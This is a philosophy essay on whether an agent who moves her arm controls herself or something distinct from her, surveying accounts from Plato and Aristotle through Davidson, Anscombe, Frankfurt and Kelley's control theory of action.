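# Controlling one's own body, a tool and another agent

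## The question and the terms it needs

Bodily control is an agent's control over the movements of its own body, as when a person raises her arm or a dog turns its head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent that moves is controlling itself or controlling something else, a body that happens to respond to it faster and more reliably than anything else does.

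In one week, a woman might raise her arm, hit a ball with a tennis racket, fly a drone while watching the picture from its camera on a screen, and get a colleague to open a window by telling him to. Each time, something moves as she wanted it to. If she controls the racket, the drone or the colleague, she controls something other than herself. But when she raises her arm, most people would say that she simply moved.

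The difference is hard to state. Attachment doesn't separate her arm from a tool, because a prosthetic hand is attached to her too. Nor does being able to raise her arm without doing anything else first, because a practised player can swing a racket without thinking about her wrist. Reliability doesn't separate them either, since her arm usually does what she wants, but a leg that has gone to sleep does so less well than a good drone. Having no aims of its own distinguishes the arm from the colleague but not from the racket. Her arm can also move before she has decided anything, as when it jerks back from a hot pan, much as a drone keeps itself level while the pilot thinks about where to go.

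One can also doubt that an action has two parts to relate. According to Zárdai, in *Agents in Movement*, the most influential views of action divide an agent's moving into a cause and its effect, and nothing justifies the division. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask what the woman controls when she raises her arm, because raising it is a single thing that she does.

### Causing and controlling

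To control something, the woman must do more than cause it to move. *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* (Dennett, 2019) illustrates this by contrasting remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who fires a rifle causes the bullet's flight, but once the bullet has left the barrel, a gust can push it off line and nobody can correct it. A guided missile has a sensor that registers how far its heading is from the target, and its fins move to reduce the difference. The sensor then takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats until impact. This loop uses feedback, which is information about how a process is going that changes how the process continues. The tennis stroke has some of each, since the player can adjust the racket during a slow swing but cannot correct the ball's path after it leaves the strings.

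Control is steering something towards an aim, normally by using information about its progress to correct its course. Sometimes, though, a controller has nothing to correct. In *The Problem of Action* (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with the speed and direction, so he never touches anything. Frankfurt thought the car was still under the driver's guidance because he was ready and able to intervene. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, calls this a passive form of control and explains why a theory of action needs one. If controlling were always something we do, and doing something always meant controlling, explaining action in terms of control would be circular.

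In the third chapter of *Elbow Room* (1984), Dennett defined control roughly as follows: A controls B when A can bring B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. So the drone pilot has control if she can make the drone climb, turn or hover as she pleases, within what drones can do. The definition does not mention feedback, but in a windy field she will need feedback to keep meeting it. The definition also requires the controller to want something. The past causes a great deal of what people do, but it does not control them, because it wants nothing and cannot adjust anything in light of how things turn out. Yee (1993), in a review of *Elbow Room*, gives the book's basic thesis as the claim that most of the fuss about free will comes from summoning bogeymen, and the idea that the past controls us looks like a good candidate for one.

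Some definitions of control don't require correction. The research poster *Control* treats control as a matter of degree, so that an agent controls a state of affairs to the extent that her wants and intentions cause it, in the right way, and make it probable. On that definition, a marksman with a good rifle has a high degree of control over where the bullet lands. People do praise a good shot for his control, but he steers only the rifle, and he can't steer the bullet after he fires. The poster's own example is a tightrope walker, who controls both his body and the rope to a high degree. This example shows a limitation of the definition, which measures how much control he has over each but leaves open whether controlling his body is a different kind of thing from controlling the rope.

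The phrase "in the right way" is hard to spell out even when only one person is involved. Donald Davidson, who helped shape the view that actions are movements caused by the agent's reasons, imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His own desire and belief have caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally. Di Nucci argues that the case troubles us because the climber has lost control of his hand. He adds that an intuition about control does not prove that a theory of action must contain a control condition. Defenders of the causal view have tried to capture the intuition by other means, unsuccessfully in his judgement. Either way, a movement can be caused by a person's own mind without being under that person's control.

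The colleague at the window is a separate agent, with his own aims and control over his own movements, and writers disagree on whether anyone can control such an agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects definitions of control from different fields. Under one definition from management, managers have control when they ensure that the people they supervise carry out the managers' strategies. At the other extreme, Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that nobody can command a system from outside, only perturb it. A contributor to Closed Loop, a periodical about people as control systems, writes that he can control a hammer perfectly and never come into conflict with it, because it has no wants. If he treats his daughter or his wife the same way, he can expect a fight. tsvibt (2022), in a post on the notion of control, describes a case in between, where one party controls a thing by controlling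 how another party controls it. That fits the office example well enough, since the woman affects what the colleague aims at and he steers his own arm.

### Two senses of controlling oneself

The question about the raised arm is whether bodily control is reflexive control or control over something distinct from the one who exercises it. Reflexive control is an individual's control over its own movements, whatever its desires are like. It differs from self-control in the everyday sense, which is sticking to one's judgement despite temptation or impulse, as when someone stops herself from shouting or taking the last slice of cake.

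Usage in the literature is inconsistent. Dennett (2018), in *Nijmegen Lectures October 2018*, describes autonomy as self-control and attributes a simple form of it to bacteria, oak trees and ants. He means something much closer to reflexive control than to resisting temptation.

Control over one's behaviour and self-control can each fail without the other failing. A man who has sworn off drink might pour himself a whisky exactly to the line and carry the full glass across the room without spilling any. His control over his hand is excellent, but his self-control has failed. Henden (2008), in *What is Self-Control?*, makes the same point with a smoker who has decided to quit but lights up anyway, starting and completing the action deliberately. He also describes a small failure of control over behaviour that is not a failure of self-control, in which someone at a vending machine means to buy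 a decaffeinated coffee but, not paying attention, is surprised to find that she has pressed the button for cappuccino.

A person can exercise self-control without any bodily control. Suppose a woman completely paralysed by illness has resolved to stop going over an old quarrel. Every evening she is strongly tempted to return to it, because the speeches she composes are satisfying, but each time she turns her attention to something else. Although she moves no muscle, she holds to her judgement against an impulse as truly as someone who pushes a plate of food away.

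*The contours of control* offers a way to connect the two notions. It measures an agent's control by how often she would succeed in carrying out an intention across a large and well-chosen range of circumstances. It separates circumstances with interfering motivation ("hot") from those without it ("cold"). The whisky drinker has excellent cold control over his hands, but in hot circumstances he often fails to carry out his intention to stay sober.

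Philosophers have given three kinds of account of what happens when self-control succeeds, and Henden illustrates them with a smoker called Sue. She wants the cigarette in front of her but also wants not to smoke it, and thinks she has most reason not to. A therapist has taught her to picture a pair of cancerous lungs whenever the urge comes. She pictures them, feels revolted, and leaves the cigarette alone. Each account has to explain what made her use the technique.

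The desire account, which Alfred Mele has defended, explains Sue's self-control by a further desire to act in line with what she takes to be her better reasons. Henden objects that Sue would then be unable to control herself if she were so severely depressed that she no longer cared how her life went, whereas even severely depressed people sometimes manage it. He suggests that an intention she formed earlier might keep moving her after the desire behind it has gone. He also thinks that self-control can fail even when the desire is present. In his example, Joe cares how his life goes, judges that he should stay at home before a working day, and could easily do so, but goes out drinking with an old friend.

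The cognitive-dispositional account, associated with Jeanette Kennett and Michael Smith, appeals to skill. On this account, Sue is disposed to think of the lungs when the craving comes, and she needs no extra motive because having a thought is not an intentional action. Henden replies that the craving draws her attention to the cigarette, and that turning her attention elsewhere takes effort, which is something she does. This seems right to me for ordinary temptation.

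On the volitional account, self-control is an exercise of the will, a capacity to decide and act that does not simply follow from one's desires. R. Jay Wallace holds that the other two accounts turn the agent into a bystander to a conflict between forces inside her. Henden largely agrees, but asks why Sue resists on one occasion and gives in on another if all her desires and thoughts were the same. He attributes the difference to will-power, which he treats as a source of motivation in its own right.

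Wallace's complaint has a parallel in the case of the arm. A person who takes a cold shower to weaken an appetite is managing her desires much as she might manage a difficult dog. Even self-control can therefore look like the control of something else, so Henden has to say which part of her psychology is the self. He locates it in what she takes herself to have most reason to do. This leads him to disagree with Mele about a nervous boy who steels himself to join a break-in he thinks is wrong. Mele calls this "errant" self-control, but Henden holds that the boy controls his action and not himself. An account of reflexive control cannot use this notion of the self, because many creatures move about without taking themselves to have reasons for anything.

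A formal result seems to rule out reflexive control. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) models a device as having a setting and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device controls a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", one setting makes the true answer "yes" and another makes it "no", and the device's conclusion matches the answer in both cases. If the quantity is the device's own conclusion, one such question is whether that conclusion is "no". The true answer is always the opposite of the conclusion, so the two can never match, and no device can control itself.

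The proof is sound, but it depends on the requirement that the device be right about what it is bringing about. The paper also defines a weaker relation, semi-control, which requires only that each value has a setting that produces it. A device whose settings fix its own conclusion can semi-control itself without contradiction. Raising an arm does not obviously require answering trick questions about oneself, so the theorem leaves ordinary cases like this one open.

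### The spider and the strings

Another of Frankfurt's examples in *The Problem of Action* uses a spider, which presumably makes no resolutions. The spider walks along the ground. Then a boy ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern, so that it covers the same ground. The spider is active only when it walks by itself. It does nothing when the boy pulls the strings, and if anyone controls its legs then, it is the boy.

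Frankfurt used the contrast between actions and mere happenings to argue against the view that intentions are what make a movement an action. *Mind and Reality* lays out the argument as follows. The contrast is the same in the lives of spiders as in the lives of people, but spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate. Intention therefore cannot explain the contrast in spiders, so it cannot explain it in people either.

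Both of the later premises are open to attack. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* discusses Frankfurt's claim alongside *Portia labiata*, a spider that stalks other spiders, including one that spits. Anyone who thinks *Portia* has intentions can make the same argument about a less intelligent animal, so this objection may only change the example. I find the other premise weaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory built on beliefs, desires and intentions can be offered as a theory of one central kind of agency that leaves room for simpler kinds. In that case, the human contrast need not be the same as the spider's.

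Either way, Frankfurt's positive proposal still stands. He thought the important question was whether the agent guides the movements as they occur. Some mechanism is ready to compensate when something interferes, and we have to ask whose guidance that amounts to. When the light fades, a mechanism in a person widens her pupils, but she is not guiding them. When she walks, a mechanism in her also makes corrections. Frankfurt says that she does not guide this mechanism, and that its activity is her guiding her legs. This is already close to the view that an agent who moves controls itself. But it assumes that we can tell which mechanisms count as the agent and which are merely inside its body, and the spider example does not show how to do that.

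### What could settle it

Arguments can show what a view implies, for instance whether someone who calls her arm a tool must also say that she moves it with another tool. Researchers who build a formal model must specify exactly where the agent stops, though the model cannot show that they chose the right boundary. Experimenters can test whether people correct an arm, a racket and another person in the same way, and whether they feel to the same degree that they produced the results. Studying patients is useful because illness can separate things that always occur together in healthy people, such as moving a hand and feeling that one is moving it. Engineers can add or remove a machine's model of its own body and see whether control still works.

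## Arguments that the body is something the self uses

The best-known ancient argument for treating the body as a tool appears in Plato's *Alcibiades 1* (W. R. M. Lamb's translation, 1927), in a conversation between Socrates and Alcibiades, an ambitious young Athenian. Socrates wants Alcibiades to take care of himself before he goes into politics, and thinks people can't take care of themselves without knowing what they are. He argues that a shoe belongs to a foot, but the craft that improves shoes does not improve feet. A man could therefore spend his life looking after his belongings while thinking he was looking after himself.

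Socrates then asks whether a man's body is himself or one of his belongings. A shoemaker cuts leather with a knife, and he is plainly different from the knife. But he also cuts with his hands and uses his eyes. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. Whoever uses a thing is different from the thing he uses.
2. A man uses his whole body.
3. So a man is different from his body, and is whatever uses and rules it.
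4. A man must be a soul, a body, or the two together.
5. The body does not rule itself, because it is the thing under rule.
6. The two together do not rule the body, because the body has no share in the ruling.
7. So a man is his soul, if he is anything at all.

Socrates concludes from this that a doctor, as a doctor, does not know himself, and that a man who falls in love with Alcibiades' body has not fallen in love with Alcibiades. For Plato, a man who tends his body is looking after something that belongs to him, and one who tends his money is looking after something even more remote. A tennis player's arm would then be closer to her than her racket, but neither would be her.

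Scholars disagree about whether Plato wrote the *Alcibiades I*. Jirsa (2009), in *Authenticity of the Alcibiades I*, traces the doubts to Friedrich Schleiermacher, who dismissed the dialogue as too poor to be Plato's in his preface to an 1809 German translation. Ancient readers generally accepted it, and some Platonists made it the first dialogue for beginners to read. Several scholars have defended it again since the 1980s, and Gerard Ledger's statistical study found its style closest to that of the *Gorgias* and the *Meno*. Jirsa finds the objections weak but considers the debate far from finished, though the merit of the dialogue's argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

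### Does a user always differ from what he uses?

Socrates admits that he has proved his point "tolerably, though not exactly". Werner (2013), in *The Self-Seeing Soul in the Alcibiades I*, calls the reasoning shaky. One of Werner's objections, taken from David Johnson, is that Socrates never considers whether someone might use a soul or whether a soul might rule itself.

This is a serious gap. A chess player uses her memory and her powers of concentration. If users always differ from what they use, she is neither of these, and if putting her whole mind to a problem counts as using it, she is not her mind either. Socrates could reply that she doesn't use her mind in the same sense that a shoemaker uses a knife, but then he needs a reason to think that the shoemaker uses his hands in that sense.

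People also seem to use themselves in some everyday cases. A man who stands in a doorway to stop the door from closing uses himself as a doorstop. Socrates would presumably say that the man uses only his body. But Socrates can say this only by assuming that the man and his body are two things, which is what he set out to prove.

The step from hands and eyes to the whole body is harder to justify. A shoemaker is not his hands, since a whole differs from any one of its parts. He may use every part of his body at some time and differ from each of them, but it doesn't follow that he differs from all of them put together. A committee can call on each of its members in turn without being anything more than those members.

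Socrates relies on a similar assumption when he turns from using to ruling. He says that the body cannot rule itself because it is ruled, which assumes that nothing can be both ruler and ruled. But he has been urging Alcibiades to know and take care of himself, which would make Alcibiades both the knower and the thing known. If someone can know and care for himself, something might also be able to rule itself. Socrates also denies that soul and body rule together, on the ground that the body has no share in ruling. That reason is no better, since a crew can sail a ship even if its cook has no share in the steering.

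### Masters, statesmen and limbs

Aristotle, in *Politics*, kept the idea that the soul rules the body, and distinguished this rule, which he compared to a master's over a slave, from the intellect's rule over the appetites, which he compared to a statesman's or king's over free people. The thirteenth-century theologian Aquinas explained the comparison with slavery by saying that a healthy hand or foot moves as soon as reason commands it and has no more right to rebel than a slave has. Appetites can resist reason. A man can tell himself not to want a third helping and still want it, which is why self-control in the everyday sense often takes effort when lifting a fork does not.

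Aristotle was defending slavery in these chapters. He classed a slave as a living instrument, like a ship pilot's lookout, as opposed to a lifeless one, like the rudder. He also called the slave "a living but separated part" of the master's body, which makes the arm an attached slave. If being attached were the only difference, the raised arm and the obedient colleague at the window would be two cases of the same thing.

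A person does not control an arm the way a master controls a slave, because a slave can understand an order and an arm cannot. Even on Aristotle's account, a slave has enough reason to follow someone else's. A master can tell him to open a window and leave him to work out how to reach the latch, but a person moving an arm has to do all the working out. A slave can also refuse, whatever the law allows his master to do to him, because he has aims of his own and moves his own limbs. An arm that fails to rise because it is numb or strapped down has not refused. In this respect an arm is more like a ship's rudder, Aristotle's example of a lifeless tool, than the ship's lookout, his example of a living one. A master's rule over a slave is the coercion of a separate agent, so it is a poor model of bodily control.

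### How a thing can move itself

Socrates assumed that a ruler and its subject must be different things. Aristotle argued for something close to this in *Physics*. When a man moves a stone with a stick, the stick moves the stone, the hand moves the stick, and the man moves the hand. Aristotle argued that such a chain must have a first mover, since without one nothing further along would move. He made the same point about instruments. Anything that moves another thing does so either with itself or with some third thing, and a chain of instruments must start with something that needs no instrument.

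In this example the chain ends with the man, who moves himself. Aristotle denied that a thing could move itself as a whole. He argued that whatever heats something must already be hot, while the thing it heats must not yet be hot, so a thing that heated itself as a whole would be hot and not hot at the same time. Similarly, a person who taught himself a geometry lesson would have to know it already and still have to learn it. Aristotle concluded that every self-mover contains a part that does the moving and a part that it moves.

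Aristotle imagined a self-mover, ABG, in which A moves B without being in motion itself, and B moves G, which moves nothing. Without G, AB still moves itself, while G lies still. Without A, nothing moves, because B only passes on the motion it gets from A. Strictly speaking, then, the self-mover is AB, and it moves itself because it contains A. He also denied that A and B could each move the other, partly because there would then be no first mover.

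If the same reasoning applies to control, it casts doubt on whether anyone literally controls herself. If the woman raising her arm is A, she controls B, which is something other than her, and Socrates was right. If she is A and B together, one part of her controls another, but neither part controls itself. Dividing A again would only produce a smaller controller and another thing for it to control.

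The threat is weaker if a whole can act through its parts. A cat washes itself, even though its tongue washes its fur. Aristotle still said that AB moves itself when part A moves part B. He ruled out only a thing moving itself as a whole, so that it is both mover and moved in the same respect at the same time, and raising an arm may not require that.

Aristotle's division also suits starting a movement better than steering one. He held that B acts back on A only accidentally, because A has no need of it. But someone reaching for a cup needs to know where her hand is to decide how to move it next. If one part of her moved the arm and took nothing back from it, she could not correct the movement, just as the rifleman cannot correct his shot after firing. Wherever there is feedback, each part keeps affecting the other. Aristotle may still be right about where motion ultimately comes from, but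 a part that nothing else can affect is unlikely to be the one in control.

### The sailor and the ship

René Descartes agreed with Socrates that the mind and the body are different things, but in the sixth of his *Meditations* (1641) he denied that he was in his body as a sailor is in a ship. A sailor finds a hole in the hull by looking. If Descartes had been related to his body in that way, he would have discovered an injury to his foot by inspecting it, and he would have understood that his body needed food without feeling hungry. Because he instead felt pain and hunger, he concluded that he and his body were so thoroughly mixed that they made up a single thing.

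Descartes's passage about the sailor and the ship concerns how someone learns about damage. A mind could feel everything that happened to its body and still move it much as a sailor turns a wheel. Descartes thought the mind moves the body, and he later named the pineal gland, a small structure in the brain, as the place where it does so. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how a thing with no size or surface could push anything, and his replies didn't satisfy her. The sailor example still shows that a body differs from a ship in one way, because a sailor needs his eyes to find a hole in the ship, while Descartes could feel his foot without using a second body.

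Arnold Geulincx, a Flemish philosopher of the next generation, denied that people move their own limbs. He held that nobody does a thing without knowing how to bring it about. People do not know how to send a signal down a nerve, and many who walk well have never heard of nerves. Geulincx inferred that someone else must be moving their legs, and he thought that God did so when they willed it. He compared a person to a baby who wants its cradle to rock. If the cradle rocks, it is because the mother has decided to rock it.

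The principle is too strict. A drone pilot can fly a drone without being able to explain how an electric motor works, and most cyclists can turn left without being able to say which way they first turn the handlebars. They know how to do these things in the sense that they succeed reliably and correct things that go wrong. If ignorance of the mechanism ruled out control, it would rule out control of most modern tools too. Geulincx's doubt therefore gives no reason either to class the arm as a tool or to distinguish it from tools.

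David Hume raised a more modest doubt in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He accepted that our limbs move when we will them to, but denied that we are aware of any power by which the will moves them. He argued that we learn only from experience that we can move our tongue and fingers at will but not our heart or liver. A man who suddenly loses the use of a leg will often try to move it, and he is then as conscious of having the power to do so as a healthy man is. Hume also noted from anatomy that muscles and nerves, and perhaps much smaller things, have to move before the limb does. A person therefore wills one event and produces a quite different one, which she knows nothing about.

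The woman doesn't contract her muscles as a way of raising her arm, even though the anatomical point can make the arm look like the far end of a long machine. If a doctor asked her to contract a particular muscle in her shoulder, she would probably do it by raising the arm. Philosophers call raising the arm a basic action, meaning that she doesn't do it by doing something else. It can be basic even though many events inside her lead up to it. Hume also thought that our command over our own thoughts was just as limited and mysterious, so someone who looks to the soul for a kind of control that she can see working won't find it there either.

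### The instrument regress

In *The Mystery of Being* (1950), the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel argued against treating one's own body as a tool. A tool extends a power that its user's body already has, as a hammer adds to the force of an arm and a telescope adds to the range of an eye. If the body were itself a tool, its user would need a second body with powers for it to extend. If that body were also a tool, its user would need a third, and so on without end. At some point there must be a body that nobody uses. Marcel thought we should stop at the one we have, and he preferred to say that he was his body.

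Jean-Paul Sartre had reached a similar conclusion in *Being and Nothingness* (1943) by describing what it is like to write. A writer uses a pen to form letters, but he doesn't use his hand in the same way to hold the pen. While he is absorbed in writing, he doesn't experience his hand as another object to handle. His body gives him the position from which the pen, paper and lamp are near or far, and easy or hard to reach. If his body were another tool, he would need a second body from which to reach it.

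A dualist, who holds that mind and body are different things, can reply that a soul does not need a body in order to move one. The chain of instruments in *Physics* has to end in something that moves other things with itself, but the argument does not require this to be a body. Aristotle praised the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras for keeping Mind unmixed with anything else, because it could have supreme control only if it was unmixed. A dualist can add that Marcel generalized from the users of hammers and telescopes, who all happen to have bodies, to every possible user.

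This reply stops the regress, but it damages the argument about the shoemaker. Plato's Socrates extends that argument from the knife to the hand by getting Alcibiades to agree that the shoemaker uses both. If a soul moves the hand directly and the knife only by means of the hand, it uses them in different senses, and what is true of knives may not be true of hands. The dualist can still believe in souls for other reasons, but she can't treat the hand as a tool just like the knife while saying that she moves it without using anything else.

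Marcel's conclusion also goes further than his argument supports. The regress shows at most that some part of the person is not a tool, and that part could be small. Someone whose left arm is numb may lift it onto the table with her right hand, much as she would move a cushion. Anyone who thinks the brain does all the controlling could say that both arms are tools and that the brain is the part of the body nobody uses. And even if a person does not use her body, it does not follow that she is her body, because there are many things she neither uses nor is.

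### What she is when she raises her arm

Whether the woman controls herself when she raises her arm depends on what she is. Philosophers of personal identity disagree about that, and their answers lead to different conclusions about bodily control.

If a person is a soul, then whenever she controls her body she is controlling something other than herself. Her body is only the nearest and most responsive of the things she moves. She could exercise reflexive control only within the soul, for instance by directing her own attention. *Alcibiades 1* presents this view, and defenders of the view have to explain how a soul moves anything.

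Others have thought that a person is a soul and a body together. If the soul and the body are two joined things, as Descartes thought, then a person controls herself the way a cat washes itself, with one part acting on another. Aquinas, in his commentary on Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, wrote that his soul was not himself. He followed Aristotle in thinking of the soul as what makes a body a living human body. On that view, it is misleading to picture the soul as a pilot inside the person. The whole human being raises her arm, and having a soul is part of what makes her able to.

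Eric Olson, in *The Human Animal* (1997), argued that each of us is a living animal. On this view, a woman's arm is part of the animal she is, so when she raises it, she is an animal controlling its own movements. This is the clearest argument for calling bodily control reflexive. But the widening of her pupils is also a movement of that animal, so being an animal doesn't by itself explain why she controls her arm and not her pupils.

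The view that she is her brain leads to nearly the same conclusion as Socrates's, without assuming that souls exist. Her arm is outside her. She exchanges signals with it, as a pilot does with a drone, and she moves only when her head does. Thomas Nagel came near this view in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he wrote that his brain was the only part of him whose destruction he could not possibly survive. However, he did not think that he was just his brain, since he weighed much more than it did. Anyone who thinks that a person is just a brain must accept that no person has ever weighed more than a couple of kilograms.

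Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Persons and Bodies* (2000), compared a person and her body to a statue and the piece of marble it is made from. The statue and the marble are in the same place and have the same weight, but they are not the same thing, since the marble existed before the sculptor started work. Baker thought that a body similarly constitutes a person without being identical to her. Olson objects that the animal sitting in the person's chair would then also be thinking her thoughts, and presumably raising her arm, so two things would be doing what one seems to do. Baker replied that they do not count as two separate thinkers, since the animal has its thoughts only because it constitutes the person.

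If Baker is right, Socrates could be correct that a person differs from her body and still be wrong that she is a soul. Socrates allowed only that a person is a soul, a body or both together, but a person constituted by a body is none of these. Her arm would belong to her the way a marble arm belongs to a statue, and she would not be controlling anything separate from herself when she raised it.

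## Arguments that moving one's body is controlling oneself

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) what is left if we subtract the fact that his arm goes up from the fact that he raises it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry, early modern philosophers such as Descartes, Hobbes and Hume gave the simple answer that a desire or an act of will is left, and that it makes the arm go up. Socrates could have accepted this answer, because if the woman's willing makes her arm go up, her willing and her arm are separate things, like a hand and a lever.

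Many later philosophers thought instead that a person who raises her arm doesn't do anything to it. One recent theory defines action as an individual's control over its own movements.

### Basic actions

Arthur Danto coined the term "basic action" in a 1965 article. A man moves a stone by pushing it. If he could do each thing only by doing another, he would never get started. So some of his actions must be basic, meaning that he does them without doing anything else as a means, and moving a hand is normally one of them.

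This makes an arm look unlike a tool. The woman moves her racket by swinging her arm and steers her drone by pressing a stick, but she does nothing to her arm in order to raise it. Hume's point that muscles and nerves must act before the arm does seems to undermine this contrast. Davidson, in *Agency* (1971), grants that a man who points his finger may make it move by contracting muscles, and may make the muscles contract by making something happen in his brain, but denies that these are earlier actions by which the man gets himself to point. Doing something that makes his finger move is moving his finger. The man needs less knowledge than Geulincx demanded. He intends to do whatever his body needs to do, and he knows what he is doing under that description even if he doesn't know that he has a brain.

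Someone might object that tying a shoelace can't be just a movement of the fingers, because most people couldn't make the right movements without a lace in their hands and couldn't say what those movements are. Davidson replies that they can describe the movements, though not very helpfully, as just the ones that tying the lace requires.

He also asks whether it helps to say that an agent causes her own basic actions, such as raising her arm. Suppose that her causing the action is a separate event. If that event is itself an action, then raising her arm wasn't basic. If it isn't an action, the explanation of her agency relies on something more obscure than what it was meant to explain. But if her causing the action isn't a separate event, then saying that she caused it is only saying that the action was hers.

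If Davidson is right, the woman doesn't raise her arm by doing something else. But it doesn't follow that she and her arm belong to the same thing. A dualist who thinks a soul moves the arm directly can accept the whole argument and add that raising the arm is one of the soul's basic actions.

Danto and Davidson disagreed about actions that have effects beyond the body. Danto thought that a man who moves a stone with his hand performs two actions, one of which causes the other. Davidson thought that he performs only one. In Davidson's example, a queen kills a king by moving her hand so that poison pours into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, even though the poison has not yet killed him. Davidson held that moving her hand and killing the king are a single action, which we can describe either as a movement or by its result. He concluded that "We never do more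 than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", although in 1979 he added a note warning that the sentence misleads out of context.

On this view, the movement of the tennis player's arm is her action, while the movement of her racket, like the flight of the ball, is an effect of that action. This difference doesn't depend on attachment or reliability.

But the things we can move by a basic action don't match the parts of our bodies very closely. *Action and Aberration* points out that we usually raise an arm without doing anything else to raise it, but a woman who lifts her left arm with her right is an exception. Mikayla Kelley, in *A Control Theory of Action*, describes brain implants that let paralysed people move prosthetic limbs through a nearby computer. Someone with such an implant and a prosthetic leg can kick just by intending to. A machine connects her intention to the kick,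 but she performs no further action. Since a person can move her own arm indirectly and a device directly, we can't tell what her body is by asking what she moves directly.

### Knowing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe drew attention to how people know what they are doing. If someone asks a woman why she is raising her arm, she can normally answer without checking that it is going up. If she replies that she hadn't noticed, she wasn't raising it intentionally. Anscombe called the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions practical knowledge. It helps bring about the action, whereas an observer's knowledge depends on what happens.

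Anscombe's examples don't support using knowledge without observation to separate limbs from tools. A drone pilot has to look at her screen, but Anscombe observed that if she shut her eyes and wrote something with a pen, she could say what she was writing, and those words would nearly always appear on the paper. A good tennis player likewise knows that she is hitting a backhand before she sees where the ball goes. Anscombe also imagined a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. She admitted that he would need superhuman powers of imagination, but thought that he would have practical knowledge of what was being built. If so, practical knowledge can extend to work that other people do.

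Davidson doubted that practical knowledge always accompanies intentional action, even when the agent acts alone. A man writing with carbon paper may intend to make ten copies and succeed, while knowing only that he is trying. Davidson also thought that someone can know an event under one description and not another. A markswoman may know that she is moving her finger but not that she is hitting the bull's-eye, although on his view these are the same action. If he is right, what she knows without looking can't show where her action ends and the gun's operation begins.

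Anscombe mentioned another kind of knowledge that gives a better contrast between the body and a tool. People can usually tell where their limbs are without looking, even when they aren't doing anything with them, and without inferring it from sensations such as a tingle in the knee. The woman can close her eyes and say whether her arm is bent, but she can't say whether her racket is still lying on the bench. When she picks the racket up, she can feel roughly where its head is because its weight pulls on her hand, but she knows where her hand is without having to feel it pull on something else.

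This difference between limbs and ordinary tools is real, but it concerns perception. Anscombe noted that people also know without looking that their leg has kicked when a doctor taps the knee. They don't control that kick, so knowing about a movement from the inside doesn't make it one's own doing.

### Guidance and whose it is

The nervous climber's desire and belief come before his hand opens, just as they would if he let go deliberately. Frankfurt thought such cases would keep arising as long as philosophers defined action by what comes before it. His guidance account, which he illustrated with the spider, instead defines action by whether a mechanism of the agent's is ready to correct the movement as it happens.

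If someone bumps the woman's elbow as she raises her arm to wave, she pushes a little harder and the arm keeps going up. A twitch doesn't adjust in this way, and neither does the climber's hand. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he would loosen his grip in the same way even if the rope were stickier or had a safety latch.

The main difficulty is that Frankfurt never said why some of the body's correcting mechanisms amount to the agent's guidance and others, such as those that adjust the pupils, don't. In *Guidance of Visual Attention*, Buehler therefore requires any theory of agency to explain when we can attribute the guidance of a process to the whole individual. The circulatory system, rather than the whole animal, moves nutrients around. Similarly, when a woman reaches for an apple, many of the representations of how far each finger should bend belong only to her motor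 system.

Buehler suggests an answer for primates, based on psychological research into attention. A macaque hunting for raspberries moves its attention from one part of a bush to the next. If something bright appears at the edge of its view, its attention jumps there whether or not it is looking for bright things. Buehler argues that the macaque guides the first kind of shift because its central executive system controls that shift. This system coordinates information from the senses and other psychological capacities. It can switch between tasks, keep relevant memories active and suppress distractions. Buehler conjectures that some central structure does comparable work in every agent, though he doesn't claim that spiders have a central executive system.

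Unlike Frankfurt's answer, Buehler's gives researchers something to look for. But a central executive system is still only part of a macaque. If activity in the motor system doesn't automatically count as the macaque's own activity, Buehler needs to explain why activity in the executive system does. He argues that it does because the executive system integrates the animal's different capacities. That makes its activity a better candidate for the macaque's own than the pupil reflex, but perhaps only because the system is a more important part of the animal.

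Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that the guidance account also conflicts with a thought experiment Frankfurt published in 1969. In it, a man does something on his own initiative while someone else waits, ready to make him do it if he shows any sign of changing his mind. Frankfurt thought the man could be responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise. But if guiding an action means being able to step in and change its course, it is hard to see how the man was guiding his. Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, finds problems in recent versions of the account and argues that Anscombe's approach deals better with passive, automatic and habitual actions.

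### Kelley's control theory

Kelley's theory is that an action is a movement that the mover controls. She uses "movement" broadly, for any change in an individual's mental or physical properties, so imagining a sunrise can count. The theory covers what she calls reflexive action, meaning action that succeeds by the agent's own standard. When acid corrodes metal, it doesn't succeed at anything, because it has no standard of its own to meet.

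She begins with a more general relation, in which a controller controls the movement of some individual, who may be the controller or someone else. The relation holds only under a description of the movement. If a woman waves to a friend and knocks over a cup with the same arm movement, she may control it as a wave but not as knocking over the cup. Three conditions must hold for a controller to control a mover's doing something.

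1. **Aim condition.** While the mover does it, the controller aims at the mover's doing it. This means that the controller represents it in a positive way, or as something to bring about, and that the representation belongs to the controller and not merely to one of the controller's subsystems.
2. **Modal condition.** The movement has enough modal support. That is, the mover's behaviour would still have matched the controller's aim if the circumstances, or what the controller was aiming at, had been different in various small ways.
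3. **Explanatory condition.** The facts that explain why the movement happens with this support include the controller's aim. In addition, either enough of these facts are about the controller's own body or mind, or the controller makes sufficient use of the outside facts as a means.

Control is reflexive when the controller and the mover are the same individual. Kelley adds that the individual must aim at the behaviour as its own, although this self-reference can be simple enough that many animals could manage it.

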